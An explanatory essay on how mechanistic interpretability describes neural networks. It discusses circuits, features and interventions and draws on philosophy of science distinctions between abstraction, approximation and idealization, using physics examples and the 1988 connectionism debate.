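# Abstraction and approximation in multi-level explanations of neural networks

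## Neural networks and the levels at which they are described

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, chosen by an automatic training process. Anyone with the weights can calculate the network's exact output for a given input, but the calculation is usually far too long to learn much from. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out how trained networks do what they do, therefore describe a network by the properties of the input that it encodes, by the groups of components that produce a given behaviour, or by an algorithm that a programmer could write down. These higher-level accounts leave out most of the arithmetic and sometimes predict the wrong output. A wrong prediction can mean that the account lacks some detail or that it describes the network in the wrong terms, and it is often hard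 to tell which.

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained language models on Python code. A language model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of text) from the tokens before it. Unusually, the researchers forced most of the models' weights to zero, which left few enough connections to trace by hand. In one test task, the model had to write one closing bracket after a flat list and two after a list inside another list. The researchers found a small group of components that does this and described its work in three steps: the model marks each opening bracket, counts the marks to get the nesting depth, and writes the double bracket if the depth passes a threshold.

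The component responsible for the second step averages the marks over all the tokens so far rather than counting them. Two opening brackets in twenty tokens give the same average as one in ten, so a long nested list can produce the same signal as a short flat one. Gao and colleagues used this to make the model fail. When they made a nested list very long, the model wrote a single bracket. When they put unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list, it wrote a double bracket. Lengthening the list also caused errors in ordinary models of similar ability, whose weights are mostly nonzero.

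The statement "the model counts brackets" is accurate for ordinary lists but fails on unusual ones. It may be nearly true and need a correction for length, which would make it an approximation, an inexact description whose error can be reduced. Or "counts" may name the wrong quantity, and the model may track the density of opening brackets in the text instead. The second reading seems better here, though other cases are less clear. Replacing "counts" with "averages" adds no detail, but it makes the description predict correctly in both cases where it had failed.

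### What a network computes

The basic component of a network is a unit, or neuron, which takes in a list of numbers and gives out one. It multiplies each incoming number x by a weight w, adds up the products, adds a constant b, and passes the total through a fixed function f:

a = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b)

The result a is the unit's activation. A common choice of f changes negative totals to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Units are arranged in layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs to the next. In an image classifier, the first inputs are pixel values and the last activations are scores for labels such as "dog" or "bus". Once training ends, the weights stay fixed and only the activations vary with the input.

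Most current language models are transformers, which add a way of moving information between words. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the design as a set of parallel streams, one per token. Each stream is a long list of numbers that works somewhat like memory. Components called attention heads read from the stream at one token and write to the stream at another, and layers of ordinary units (MLP layers) transform each stream separately. At the end, the network converts the last stream into a score, or logit, for every possible next token.

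A description in these terms is low-level and complete. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) calls the full trace of a network's computation on one input a "straightforward explanation". Such a trace exists for every network and every input, and it amounts to a formal proof that the network gives that output. The paper concedes that the trace is rarely a good explanation, because it is neither short nor illuminating. Millière and Buckner make a similar criticism of writing out a whole language model as one mathematical function. The formula would be correct, but a reader would still not know why the model answered a particular question as it did.

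### Features, circuits and tests of them

Interpretability researchers mostly explain neural networks in terms of features and circuits. The word "feature" can mean either a property of the input, such as a curve or a positive sentiment, or the pattern of activation that encodes the property. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, separate these meanings with a distinction from the philosophy of mind. They call the property the content of a representation and the pattern of activation its vehicle. For example, whether a model encodes the language of a text is a question about content, while whether it does so in a single neuron or in a pattern across hundreds of them is a question about vehicles.

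In the simplest arrangement, each neuron would represent one property. Early work on image networks found some neurons that appeared to do this, but many others respond to several unrelated properties. The usual hypothesis, called superposition, is that the network represents each property as a direction, meaning a particular combination of activations across many neurons, and fits in more directions than it has neurons by letting them overlap slightly. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that researchers train to approximate the first network's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Researchers treat each direction on the list as a candidate feature. The difference between the sum and the original activations is a residual that the features leave unexplained.

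A circuit is a part of the network that produces a particular behaviour. To define one, researchers represent the network as a graph, with components as nodes and the flow of information between them as edges, and pick out a subgraph. They choose how detailed the graph is. In some studies, a node is a whole attention head. Gao and colleagues used a much finer graph, in which a node is a single neuron or channel and an edge is a single nonzero weight. Their simplified diagram of the bracket circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges, though their description of the circuit leaves out another 11 attention channels and 48 neurons.

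A researcher can train a small classifier, or probe, to read a property such as part of speech off a network's activations, but the probe may succeed even if the network never uses that information. Millière and Buckner compare this to throwing block letters into a pond. With good enough instruments, one could recover the word from the ripples, but the pond does not represent it. Testing a causal claim about a feature or circuit therefore requires an intervention, in which the researcher sets something inside the network to a chosen value and observes what follows.

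The simplest intervention is ablation, which disables a component by setting its activation to zero, to its average over many inputs, or to some other uninformative value. Gao and colleagues found that the model could still do the task when they froze every node outside a circuit at its average activation, but performance collapsed when they froze only the circuit's few nodes. Such results show that a component matters, but they are less useful for showing what it does, particularly when one neuron helps encode many properties.

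An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, is more specific. A researcher runs the network on the prompt "The capital of France is", gets "Paris", and stores the activations. Replacing France with Germany in the prompt gives "Berlin". The researcher then repeats the Germany run but overwrites one component's activation with the value stored from the France run. If the network now outputs "Paris", that component carried information that separates the two prompts, and later components used it. A single swap cannot show whether the component carried the country or the already computed city. Distinguishing these hypotheses requires more prompts, chosen so that the two predict different outputs.

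### A circuit that misses the network's mistakes

Researchers commonly score a circuit by how well it preserves the network's performance on a task, averaged over many prompts. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits also reproduce the network's errors. They mainly tested GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on sentences such as "Anna and Tom went to the park, and Tom gave a bone to". The right continuation is "Anna", the name that occurs once. GPT-2 small gave the right name the higher probability on 99,116 of 100,000 test prompts.

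The team tested a well-known hand-built circuit of 26 attention heads and three circuits found by automated methods. They ablated components outside each circuit by replacing them with average values. The circuits gave the same answer as GPT-2 on 97.3 to 99.5% of the prompts it got right, but gave the same wrong answer on only 11.4 to 41.7% of the prompts it got wrong. High overall agreement is easy to achieve on a task like this, because a rule that always named the right person would match GPT-2 on about 99% of prompts while reproducing none of its errors.

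The figures also depend on the ablation method. The hand-built circuit reproduced 15.2% of the errors when the researchers replaced ablated activations with averages, and 40.6% when they used activations from a different prompt. The second method lowered the circuit's agreement on the correct prompts to 91.2%.

To test whether the circuits were missing detail, Zhang and colleagues searched for parts to add back to the hand-built circuit and chose 63, each an attention head at a particular position in the sentence. On fresh prompts, the share of errors that the circuit reproduced rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct prompts fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. The choice of parts mattered, since random additions of the same structure reproduced at most 41.3% of errors and biasing the circuit towards the repeated name reproduced 20.4%. Some of the added parts carried information about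 the object in the sentence. When the researchers replaced that information with what the network derives from the word "snack", the extended circuit returned to the correct name on 107 of the 137 errors it had newly reproduced.

Missing detail seems to explain most of these errors, although a quarter remain unexplained and the close analysis covers one circuit on one task. The detail is more than a small correction, because it gives the object a role. In the standard account of this circuit, some heads detect the repeated name and lead others to avoid copying it, and the object plays no part. The extended circuit adds 63 parts and a new variable, and it is debatable whether this makes the old account more accurate or replaces it with a different one.

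### Mechanistic explanation and its two targets

Philosophers of science largely agree that a mechanistic explanation identifies a system's parts, their activities and their causal interactions, and shows how their organisation produces the phenomenon. It is true that a language model predicts the next token, or that it multiplies matrices, but these statements only redescribe the phenomenon. Finding a part that matters is not enough either. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, complain that many studies locate a neuron or circuit with a causal effect but do not identify what operation it performs. They cite work on factual recall in which researchers located layers that carry a fact but could not reliably edit the fact by intervening on those layers.

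The phenomenon to be explained is usually a behaviour, a pattern of outputs across inputs. Even perfect knowledge of the behaviour does not reveal the internal computation that produces it, which must be explained separately. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) demonstrates this with 30 small recurrent networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and carry a memory forward. Each had learned to report whether the number of ones so far was odd or even, and all 30 were always right. The researchers then used interchange interventions to find the smallest set of units that carries the odd-or-even value in each network, counting a set as a carrier if swapping its activations succeeded more than 90% of the time. The smallest set had two units in ten of the networks, three in nineteen, and four in one.

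A network's behaviour is still evidence about its internal workings. Williams and colleagues stress that breakdowns and odd edge cases can indicate a particular algorithm. The bracket model is a good example, since a model that truly counted should not fail on long lists. High accuracy on ordinary inputs is much weaker evidence, because many algorithms can achieve it.

Whether the 30 networks compute the answer in different ways depends on how we describe them. A network that stores one bit in two units and a network that stores it in four could be following the same procedure with different parts. Saying that they follow the same procedure describes them at a different level, but "level" has several meanings that are easy to confuse, as Craver warned about science in general in *Levels* (2015).

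### Three senses of "level"

In one sense of "level", a whole is at a higher level than its parts, as a heart is at a higher level than its muscle cells. Kästner and Crook (2024), in *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, discuss the curve detectors that Chris Olah and colleagues studied in the image classifier InceptionV1. The circuit spans five early layers and about 50,000 parameters. Units near the input respond to small edge-like patterns, later units combine these into lines, and still later ones combine lines into curves. As a check, one of the researchers set the weights of an artificial version by hand, and it responded to images much as the original did. The curve circuit is a mechanism within the classifier, which is itself a mechanism, and each line detector is a mechanism within the curve circuit. Williams and colleagues argue that no level in such a nest is more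 the real mechanism than the others.

David Marr, who studied vision, meant something else. His three levels, from a book of 1982, are three questions about one system: what it computes and why, by which algorithm and representation, and in what physical machinery. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) note that this is not the part–whole sense, and the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science adds that Marr intended the scheme for any information-processing system. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, illustrate it with a cash register. The register performs addition; it does so by adding the last digits first and carrying; and it may be built from gears or from silicon. Their language-model example concerns grammar:

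| Marr's level | Claim about a language model |
|---|---|
| Computational | It can complete sentences grammatically |
| Algorithmic | It locates the subject, identifies its number, then the matching number of the verb |
| Implementation | A certain set of neurons encodes the number of the subject |

None of these claims describes a part of what another describes. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) observes that the lower two levels are also hard to separate in neural networks. In the table, neurons and weights serve as the hardware, but the weights also encode the learned procedure.

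Finally, one can describe a single process coarsely or finely. In the bracket model, one channel of the stream holds one of a great many possible numbers at each token. A coarser description gives the channel only two values, "nested" and "not nested". Both descriptions concern the same component at the same moment, so neither is about a bigger thing. The coarse one needs a rule for which numbers count as "nested", since without it nobody could check the description against the activations. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) includes this rule in its definition of an explanation, which is a pair (S, τ), where S is the circuit and τ is the mapping from the circuit's states to the values of an algorithm's variables.

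Vilas and colleagues treat the three senses as independent, but published work often mixes them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) studies networks that learned modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. It argues that networks with different circuits share one solution at a more abstract level. The paper places this solution at Marr's computational level but also calls it an algorithm, which in Marr's scheme belongs one level down. The label matters because the two levels require different evidence. Correct sums on every pair of inputs would establish that a network computes modular addition, but a claim about its algorithm needs interventions on the intermediate activations.

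## Abstraction, approximation and idealization

An abstraction leaves out detail but can still be true, as when a description sorts a channel's many possible values into "nested" and "not nested" without giving the exact numbers. An approximation is slightly false, and an idealization describes a simpler system than the one under study. Philosophers of science draw these distinctions but disagree about where the boundaries lie. Most of their examples come from physics and biology.

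### Omission and falsehood

The usual distinction between abstraction and idealization goes back to a 2005 chapter by the philosopher Martin Jones, later Thomson-Jones. *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing* (Stuart and Kozlov, 2024) quotes his view that idealization "requires the assertion of a falsehood", whereas abstraction only leaves out a truth. For example, a model of a planet's orbit abstracts from the planet's temperature if it doesn't mention it, and idealizes the planet if it deliberately gives it the wrong temperature.

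Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, draws nearly the same distinction. A description can leave things out and still be literally true, or it can include features that the thing described clearly lacks. Every description leaves things out, but a scientist could in principle avoid ever stating a falsehood. Many models do both. The simplest models of evolution track the variants of a single gene and ignore the rest of the organism, which is abstraction. They also assume an infinitely large population, which is idealization. The assumption that animals mate at random could be either, since it may be true in some populations.

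Leaving something out is harder in mathematics than in words. A person can describe a falling stone without mentioning friction, but an equation for the stone's motion has to include the total force, so leaving out the friction term means describing a stone that meets no friction. Godfrey-Smith points out that scientists who say they have "omitted" a factor have often imagined that it is absent. Similarly, a written account of a circuit can leave out an attention head, but a researcher who runs the circuit has to give that head some activation, such as its average. The researcher is then running an imagined network in which the head's output doesn't depend on its input. This helps to explain why the choice of replacement value made such a difference when Zhang and colleagues tested circuits on GPT-2's errors.

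Nicholaos Jones (2008), in *Is All Abstracting Idealizing?*, considers what would follow if omitting a property from a model always meant including its negation. A model that omitted the property "300 kelvin" would then include the property "not 300 kelvin", which would make it false of any object at 300 kelvin. Every abstraction would therefore be an idealization. The two differ only if a model can omit a property without including its negation. One argument that it can comes from the metaphysician David Armstrong, who held that there are no negative properties because a property must play a causal role. A more practical approach is to look at how people use the model. They have left a property out if they treat it as unknown or irrelevant, but if they calculate as though its value were zero, they have assumed something that may be false.

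Some philosophers think scientists do more than omit details when they abstract. Sánchez-Dorado (2025), in *Abstraction as Strategy for Worldmaking*, discusses the oceanographer Marie Tharp, who in the 1950s drew the Atlantic floor as it would look without water. Tharp had to imagine how the mountains would look, so she added shadows, and she exaggerated heights 40 times relative to distances. Sánchez-Dorado also cites Collin Rice's argument that omissions almost always distort what remains, as when a model that leaves out the environment misrepresents how genes contribute to development. *Idealization and abstraction in scientific modeling* proposes that abstraction is better understood as extracting features than as subtracting them. These are fair points about how people build models, but we can still distinguish what is missing from Tharp's finished map (the water) from what is false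 in it (the steepness of the slopes).

Arnon Levy, as Stuart and Kozlov summarise his proposal, counts one description as more abstract than another if it gives less information about the same target, as "mammal" gives less than "red-tailed chipmunk". If the animal is a lizard, both labels are false, but "mammal" is still more abstract. Jones and Godfrey-Smith tie abstraction more closely to truth, and Godfrey-Smith denies that a description can be both abstract and idealized with respect to the same feature. For neural networks, it helps to separate how detailed an account is from whether it is true, because a high-level account often leaves out a great deal and also predicts some outputs wrongly, though the omissions may be harmless. An abstraction omits detail without thereby stating anything false, but the description may still contain mistakes for other reasons.

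### Approximation and refinement

Norton (2012), in *Approximation and Idealization*, defines an approximation as an inexact description of a target system. How inexact it may be depends on the purpose, since an error of 10% can be very good in one setting and hopeless in another. One of his short examples is a body of unit mass falling through a medium that resists it weakly. Gravity adds speed at a constant rate g, and drag removes speed in proportion to the speed v that the body already has:

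dv/dt = g − kv

For a body that starts from rest, the solution is

v(t) = (g/k)(1 − e^(−kt)) = gt − gkt²/2 + gk²t³/6 − …

The series on the right has a simple interpretation. The term gt ignores drag. The next term subtracts the speed that drag would remove from a body falling at gt. This is too much, because the real body falls more slowly than that and meets less drag, so the third term adds some speed back. With g = 9.8 metres per second squared and k = 0.1 per second, the speeds in metres per second are:

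| Time | Exact | One term | Two terms | Three terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 9.33 | 9.80 | 9.31 | 9.33 |
| 10 seconds | 61.9 | 98.0 | 49.0 | 65.3 |
| 60 seconds | 97.8 | 588 | −1,176 | 2,352 |

After one second, gt is about 5% too high, and a single correction reduces the error to 0.2%. After ten seconds, gt is 58% too high. The first correction makes the speed 21% too low and the second makes it 5% too high, so each correction reduces the error but overshoots.

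After a minute, the first few corrections make the estimate worse, and with two terms the body appears to be flying upwards. The series eventually reaches the right answer, but it takes eleven terms to do better than gt alone. The body has by now almost reached the speed g/k at which drag balances gravity, so "it falls at a constant 98 metres per second" is wrong by only a quarter of one percent. This description is much simpler and does not mention time. It is better here to drop gt and start from a different idea, which someone who only added terms to gt would be slow to find.

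### Idealization as a separate system

Norton defines an idealization as another system, real or fictitious, some of whose properties inexactly describe the target. In the example, v = gt is an approximation when it only describes the body in the resisting medium. It is also exactly true of a different body, one that falls in a vacuum. Someone who introduces this second body and reasons about it has promoted the approximation to an idealization. The same idealization can work for one purpose and fail for another. Norton remarks that a clay brick can stand in for a wooden block in studying how blocks stack, but not how they float.

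Godfrey-Smith thinks the difference between describing a real thing falsely and describing an imaginary thing truly is largely practical. People tend to talk of approximation when they stay close to the real system, and of modelling when they study the imaginary system directly. The difference matters more to Norton, because there may be no such imaginary system, or it may lack the properties that made it attractive.

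Another disagreement is whether idealizations are claims at all. Mäki (2020), in *Puzzled by Idealizations and Understanding Their Functions*, objects to Jones's definition, arguing that people who idealize know the assumption is false and adopt it for a reason, so it is neither an error nor a lie. An economist who sets a country's imports and exports to zero may mean that foreign trade is too small to matter for the question, that the model applies only to countries with little trade, that the assumption makes the mathematics manageable, or that a later version will drop it. Each can be true, and each calls for different evidence. Unlike the plan to drop the assumption later, the claim that trade is negligible does not promise a refinement.

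When a researcher says that a network "implements" a short program, the program can be a description of the network or a separate system that behaves much as the network does. A separate system may approximate the network's answers on ordinary inputs well but its errors poorly.

### The centre of mass

Some descriptions omit nearly all detail and are still exact. For example, two balls joined by a light spring and released from rest in a vacuum move together and apart as they fall. In general, neither ball's speed is gt at time t, but the speed of their centre of mass, the average of their positions weighted by mass, is exactly gt.

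The reason is short. The mass of each ball times its acceleration equals the gravity on that ball plus the pull or push of the spring. Adding the two equations cancels the spring's contributions, because the spring pushes one ball as hard as it pushes the other in the opposite direction. What remains is

MA = F

where M is the total mass, A the acceleration of the centre of mass, and F the total force from outside, here Mg. The same cancellation works for any number of parts, so a thrown hammer obeys the equation as well as a pair of balls. Within Newtonian mechanics there is no error to correct. Someone who adds the stiffness of the spring can work out where each ball is, but gets the same answer as before for the centre of mass.

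This only works if F can be found without the missing detail. Suppose the balls fall through a medium. If the drag on each ball is k times its mass times its speed, the total drag depends only on the speed of the centre of mass, V, which obeys dV/dt = g − kV exactly. If one ball has more drag for its mass than the other at the same speed, the total drag depends on the speed of each ball, which can't be worked out from V. MA = F is still true, but it is no longer enough on its own to predict the motion. The formal theory of causal abstraction includes a similar requirement in its definitions, that the quantities a description keeps must be enough to determine the effects it is meant to predict.

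### Temperature and the ideal gas law

Temperature is harder to classify because people use the word for more than one thing. In a gas of single atoms, such as helium, the average kinetic energy of an atom is (3/2)k_BT, where T is the temperature and k_B is Boltzmann's constant. If "temperature" is just a name for that average on a suitable scale, it is an abstraction, because it leaves out the speed and direction of every atom without introducing any error.

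But physicists also use the temperature of a gas's surroundings to predict the energy of the gas. If N atoms can exchange heat with surroundings at temperature T, their total energy averages (3/2)Nk_BT but fluctuates around that value. For 100 atoms, the typical deviation is about 8%. For the roughly 6 × 10²³ atoms in four grams of helium, it is about one part in a trillion. The prediction is therefore an approximation, and an extremely good one for any ordinary quantity of gas. It becomes more accurate as the number of atoms grows, even though the description contains no more detail.

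The ideal gas law, PV = Nk_BT, relates the pressure P, volume V and temperature T of a gas of N molecules. It too omits the individual molecules, but it is also slightly false of every real gas, because real molecules take up space and attract each other. A standard correction, due to Johannes van der Waals, is

P = Nk_BT/(V − Nb) − aN²/V²

where b allows for the space that each molecule occupies and a for the attraction between them. In many conditions this reduces the error a good deal. The corrected law still has nothing to say about where any molecule is or how fast it moves, so a description can become much more accurate while remaining almost as abstract as before.

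The law can also serve as an idealization, since a gas of point-like molecules that exert no forces on each other would obey it exactly. Norton discusses a mathematical limit in which spherical molecules become more numerous and shrink to points. When two spheres collide, the angle at which their surfaces touch determines how they rebound, but points have no surfaces and so no such angle. After two points collide, there are six unknown quantities, three components of velocity for each point, and the conservation of momentum and energy supplies only four equations. The gas of points therefore cannot be used to calculate the outcome of a collision, although it is a good guide to pressure.

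### Limits that do not give an idealization

Norton uses simple shapes to show that taking a quantity to infinity can fail to produce a good idealization. The method works when a sphere of radius 1 is lengthened into a capsule (a cylinder with rounded ends). The ratio of the capsule's surface area to its volume approaches 2 as it gets longer, and an infinitely long cylinder of the same radius also has a ratio of 2, so the cylinder is a good idealization of a long capsule.

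Suppose instead that the sphere is stretched evenly in one direction into a cigar shape. As it lengthens, its ratio approaches 3π/4, or about 2.36, while its shape approaches the same infinite cylinder, whose ratio is 2. The ratios differ because the cigar tapers along its whole length, however long it gets, and the cylinder doesn't. The number 2.36 is therefore an excellent approximation of a long cigar's ratio, but the infinite cylinder is a poor idealization of the cigar. If the sphere grows equally in every direction, the ratio approaches zero, but there is no final shape, because an infinitely large sphere would consist of points infinitely far from its centre, and space contains no such points.

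These cases bear on a dispute in physics over whether some explanations require infinite systems. Water boils abruptly, but the mathematics of a finite number of molecules allows only very rapid, smooth changes. The physicist David Ruelle concludes that an infinite system is a necessary idealization. Norton replies that one can take the limit of the equations without imagining an infinite body of water. He illustrates this with the function (x/L)²ⁿ, which is smooth for every whole number n. When n is 100, its value is below one billionth at x = 0.9L and about 190 million at x = 1.1L. A vertical wall at x = L describes that curve very well, though the function has no vertical wall for any n.

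Norton also thinks infinite systems can do harm. In a finite row of masses joined by springs, nothing moves until something disturbs it, but an infinite row can start to move spontaneously, violating conservation of energy. Physicists exclude such behaviour by adding conditions to the infinite system, which they choose using their knowledge of how finite systems behave. His argument is persuasive in these cases, since the approximation provides everything the physicist needs. Idealizations that do not come from a limit, such as a body in a vacuum, are mostly less dangerous.

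### Three tests

Three questions separate most of these cases:

1. Is any part of the description false of its target?
2. Is there an error that shrinks as detail is added?
3. Does the added detail improve the answer or change the question?

Whether a description is false depends on what it claims. "The speed after one second is 9.8 m/s" is false of the falling body, but "the speed is 9.8 m/s, give or take 0.5" is true. Adding a margin of error turns an approximation into an abstraction, a vaguer statement that omits the exact value. Similarly, a researcher can claim that a circuit matches the network on at least 97% of some set of prompts. This is honest, but it doesn't identify the prompts on which the two differ, and those may be the interesting ones.

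Whether an error shrinks depends on how and where one measures it. In the falling-body example, corrections can reduce the error after one second but increase it after sixty. In more complicated models, it may be unclear what counts as restoring a detail. *Deidealization* argues that models are much less flexible than philosophers have assumed and that restoring detail is creative work. *Models Don't Decompose That Way* goes further, claiming that most idealized models distort their targets throughout, so nobody can divide the models into accurate and inaccurate parts. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, agree that the standard picture of removing idealizations is too simple, but argue that scientists can still justify using a model.

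Neural networks are easier to study in one respect, because their complete low-level description is available and a researcher can restore omitted components and measure the effect. The effect may still be mixed. The parts that Zhang and colleagues restored to their circuit helped with GPT-2's errors but made it slightly worse elsewhere.

Added detail answers a different question when the original answer could not be improved. For example, the stiffness of the spring doesn't help predict how the centre of mass moves, but it is needed to predict when the balls will collide. A drag term, by contrast, gives a better answer to the question that gt was meant to answer. Philosophers disagree about the separate question of whether detail can improve an explanation without changing the answer.

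Since omission and inexactness are independent, a description can have both, either or neither:

| | Exact | Approximate |
|---|---|---|
| **Abstract** | The centre of mass of two balls on a spring, falling in a vacuum | The ideal gas law, applied to a real gas |
| **Not abstract** | The full solution for the falling body | The two-term series for the falling body |

The entries in the bottom row are "not abstract" only by comparison with the equation dv/dt = g − kv, since they use every quantity in it. The equation leaves out the body's colour and chemistry, and every description of a physical object leaves out something. For a trained network, the low-level description is a more natural standard of comparison. A full trace of the network's computation omits nothing from that description and belongs at the bottom left. The same trace with every weight rounded to two decimal places belongs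 at the bottom right.

The claim that Gao and colleagues' model "counts" brackets belongs at the top right of the table, because it omits most of the network and gives wrong predictions for long lists. Its position there does not determine how to improve it. One could keep the word "counts" and add a correction for each list length, much as one can keep adding terms to gt. One could also replace "counts" with "averages", which is more like noticing that the falling body has reached a constant speed.

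## The 1988 dispute over symbolic descriptions of neural networks

In the 1980s, philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about whether symbols and rules could describe a neural network exactly or only roughly. They were mainly interested in the human mind. On the established view, which its defenders called Classical, the mind works like a computer program that stores symbols for things such as coffee and combines them according to rules. Connectionists modelled thinking with neural networks instead. If they were right, the symbolic theories might exactly describe what the networks did, approximate it, or be wrong.

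### Intuition and Ohm's law

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, proposed that a neural network does intuitive work such as perception, fluent speech, and the physics problem-solving in which an expert often sees the answer without consciously applying one rule after another, as a beginner does. He thought that a complete, formal and precise description of this work was practical only at the "subconceptual level" of units and weights. Descriptions at the "conceptual level", which use the concepts people consciously think with, are incomplete, vague or slightly wrong. He conceded to critics that an exact conceptual account might exist in principle, but thought it would be too unwieldy to use. For example, one could make "the model counts brackets" exact by listing every exception, but readers would learn little from the list.

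His main reason was that a concept corresponds to a pattern of activity over many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns. If we subtract a network's pattern for a cup without coffee from its pattern for a cup with coffee, the remainder should represent coffee, but it includes features such as brown liquid touching porcelain. If we start with a can of coffee instead, we get a different remainder. The two remainders are similar enough for the network to treat them similarly, but neither is a fixed symbol that could be moved unchanged from one thought to another.

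Smolensky also described a network that answers questions about a simple electrical circuit, such as what happens to the voltages if one resistance increases. Some units represent features of the answer, such as whether the current rises or falls. Others represent combinations of features that the laws of physics allow. No unit contains Ohm's law, which relates voltage, current and resistance. The units adjust one another hundreds of times until the network settles on an answer. Parts of the answer emerge in roughly the order a rule-based program would derive them.

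If the question has one right answer and the network has unlimited time, the network provably finds that answer, so it behaves as though it contained Ohm's law. With less time it can get the answer wrong. Given contradictory information, it satisfies as many of the laws as it can. Ohm's law therefore describes the limit that the network's answers approach as it gets more time. As in Norton's examples from physics, we can use this limit without imagining a network that has already run forever.

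Smolensky argued that symbolic models relate to connectionist models as classical mechanics relates to quantum mechanics, not as a program relates to its compiled code. A computer that runs compiled code correctly does exactly what the program specifies. Classical mechanics only approximates quantum mechanics, and its laws hold closely for planets but fail for electrons.

### Three systems and the exact-level rule

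Smolensky imagined three systems performing the same mental task: a brain, a computer running a connectionist model, and a computer running a symbolic program. The table shows how precisely he thought one could describe each system at each level.

| Level of description | Brain | Connectionist model | Symbolic program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conceptual, for intuition | | Rough approximation | Exact |
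| Conceptual, for conscious use of rules | | Good approximation | Exact |
| Subconceptual | Good approximation | Exact | |
| Neural | Exact | | |

Symbolic description is rated as more accurate for conscious use of rules than for intuition. A network that understood language could store a rule as a sentence, recall it and carry it out, so describing the network as following that rule would be nearly right. The "good approximation" rating for the brain was a hope for future research.

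The symbolic program has no entries below the conceptual level because, Smolensky argued, we can predict a system's high-level behaviour while ignoring every level below the highest one at which an exact description exists. We can in principle make the prediction at that level, and working at a lower one would presumably be harder. Someone predicting a chess program's next move can ignore the transistors. To predict a connectionist model's behaviour, we have to go down to the units, but we can ignore how the computer simulates them.

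The rule fits the centre of mass of two falling balls joined by a spring, because we can predict the centre's motion exactly without knowing the spring's stiffness. The rule is less helpful for descriptions that are nearly exact. The description "the model counts brackets" predicts the right output for ordinary lists, so we could ignore the units in those cases, but we may have to study the units to find out which lists are ordinary.

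### Networks as machinery for symbols

Fodor and Pylyshyn, in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, another paper of 1988, defended the Classical view. They accepted that the brain might be a connectionist network. But a network can implement a symbolic system, just as transistors can, and they thought that connectionism made sense only as a theory of the implementation. In that case, the symbolic account of the mind would be an exact abstraction, since it would omit the units without saying anything false about the thinking. (Researchers now test such claims about artificial networks by intervening on their activations.)

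Fodor and Pylyshyn's best-known argument starts from the fact that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. The Classical view easily explains this because it holds that the two thoughts have the same parts in a different arrangement. A network, however, could have a unit for the first thought and none for the second. Connectionists could choose to build only networks that have both, but Fodor and Pylyshyn asked what mechanism ensures that real minds capable of one thought are also capable of the other. They said the only known mechanism was a system of structured symbols.

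They also criticised the idea that a symbol might keep only approximately the same meaning across contexts. If turtles are slower than rabbits, and rabbits are slower than Ferraris, then turtles are slower than Ferraris. This inference depends on "slower than" meaning the same thing each time. If the meaning shifts, as the meaning of "coffee" does between cups and cans, we need to know how similar the meanings must be for the inference to stay valid. Smolensky's article doesn't answer this in general. His circuit network shows that a system without fixed rules can reliably reach the right conclusions, but only for one circuit, and he built the knowledge in by hand.

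*Connectionism and the language of thought* (1994) presents Fodor and Pylyshyn's challenge as a dilemma. If a network's representations have no structure, it can only associate them, which won't account for much of human thought. If they do have structure, the network merely implements a symbolic system. In *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, Chater and Oaksford (1990) replied to Fodor and Pylyshyn that connectionists had often built networks with structured representations, so structure couldn't be the main point of disagreement. Smolensky denied that every network with structured representations implements a symbolic program. He complained that critics recognised only two positions, that networks implement symbolic systems or that networks do away with such systems. Some commentators accused him of holding the first position, and others the second.

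He used "implementation" to mean a perfect match, in which the system's high-level states change exactly as the symbolic program specifies. Fodor and Pylyshyn did not expect people to reason perfectly. They said it would be neither surprising nor interesting if a mind could draw an inference from short premises but not from long ones of the same kind. A defender of the Classical view might similarly attribute the bracket model's failure on long lists to limited memory. But limited memory doesn't explain the errors caused by unmatched brackets in a comment, because those errors can occur even when the list is short.

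### Stich's argument that the symbols do not exist

The philosopher Stephen Stich thought that Smolensky had underestimated how radical his own view was. Stich, in *From connectionism to eliminativism*, a commentary published with Smolensky's article, argued that if connectionist models succeed across psychology, the symbols in the older theories do not exist. This is a form of eliminativism, the view that some supposed kind of thing is not real. A simple version of the argument has three premises:

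1. The generalizations of symbolic theories hold only approximately and in limited domains.
2. A theory whose generalizations hold only in this way is false.
3. The things that a false theory posits do not exist.

The first premise is Smolensky's own thesis, which both men regarded as unproven. Stich himself rejected the third as a general principle. Ptolemy was badly wrong about how the planets move, but nobody concludes that the planets he described do not exist. In Stich's more careful version, the things a false theory posits do not exist if the better theory contains nothing similar enough to identify them with. He admitted that deciding what counts as similar enough is a "judgment call".

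His favourite comparison was with caloric, the elastic fluid that the chemist Antoine Lavoisier used to explain heat in the eighteenth century. Caloric was supposed to spread through bodies. The theory made many correct predictions, but physicists replaced it with the kinetic theory, which explains heat as the motion of molecules and posits no such fluid. All three premises are true in this case. Even so, part of the caloric theory survived. Physicists still accept the second law of thermodynamics, which Sadi Carnot arrived at by reasoning about flowing caloric.

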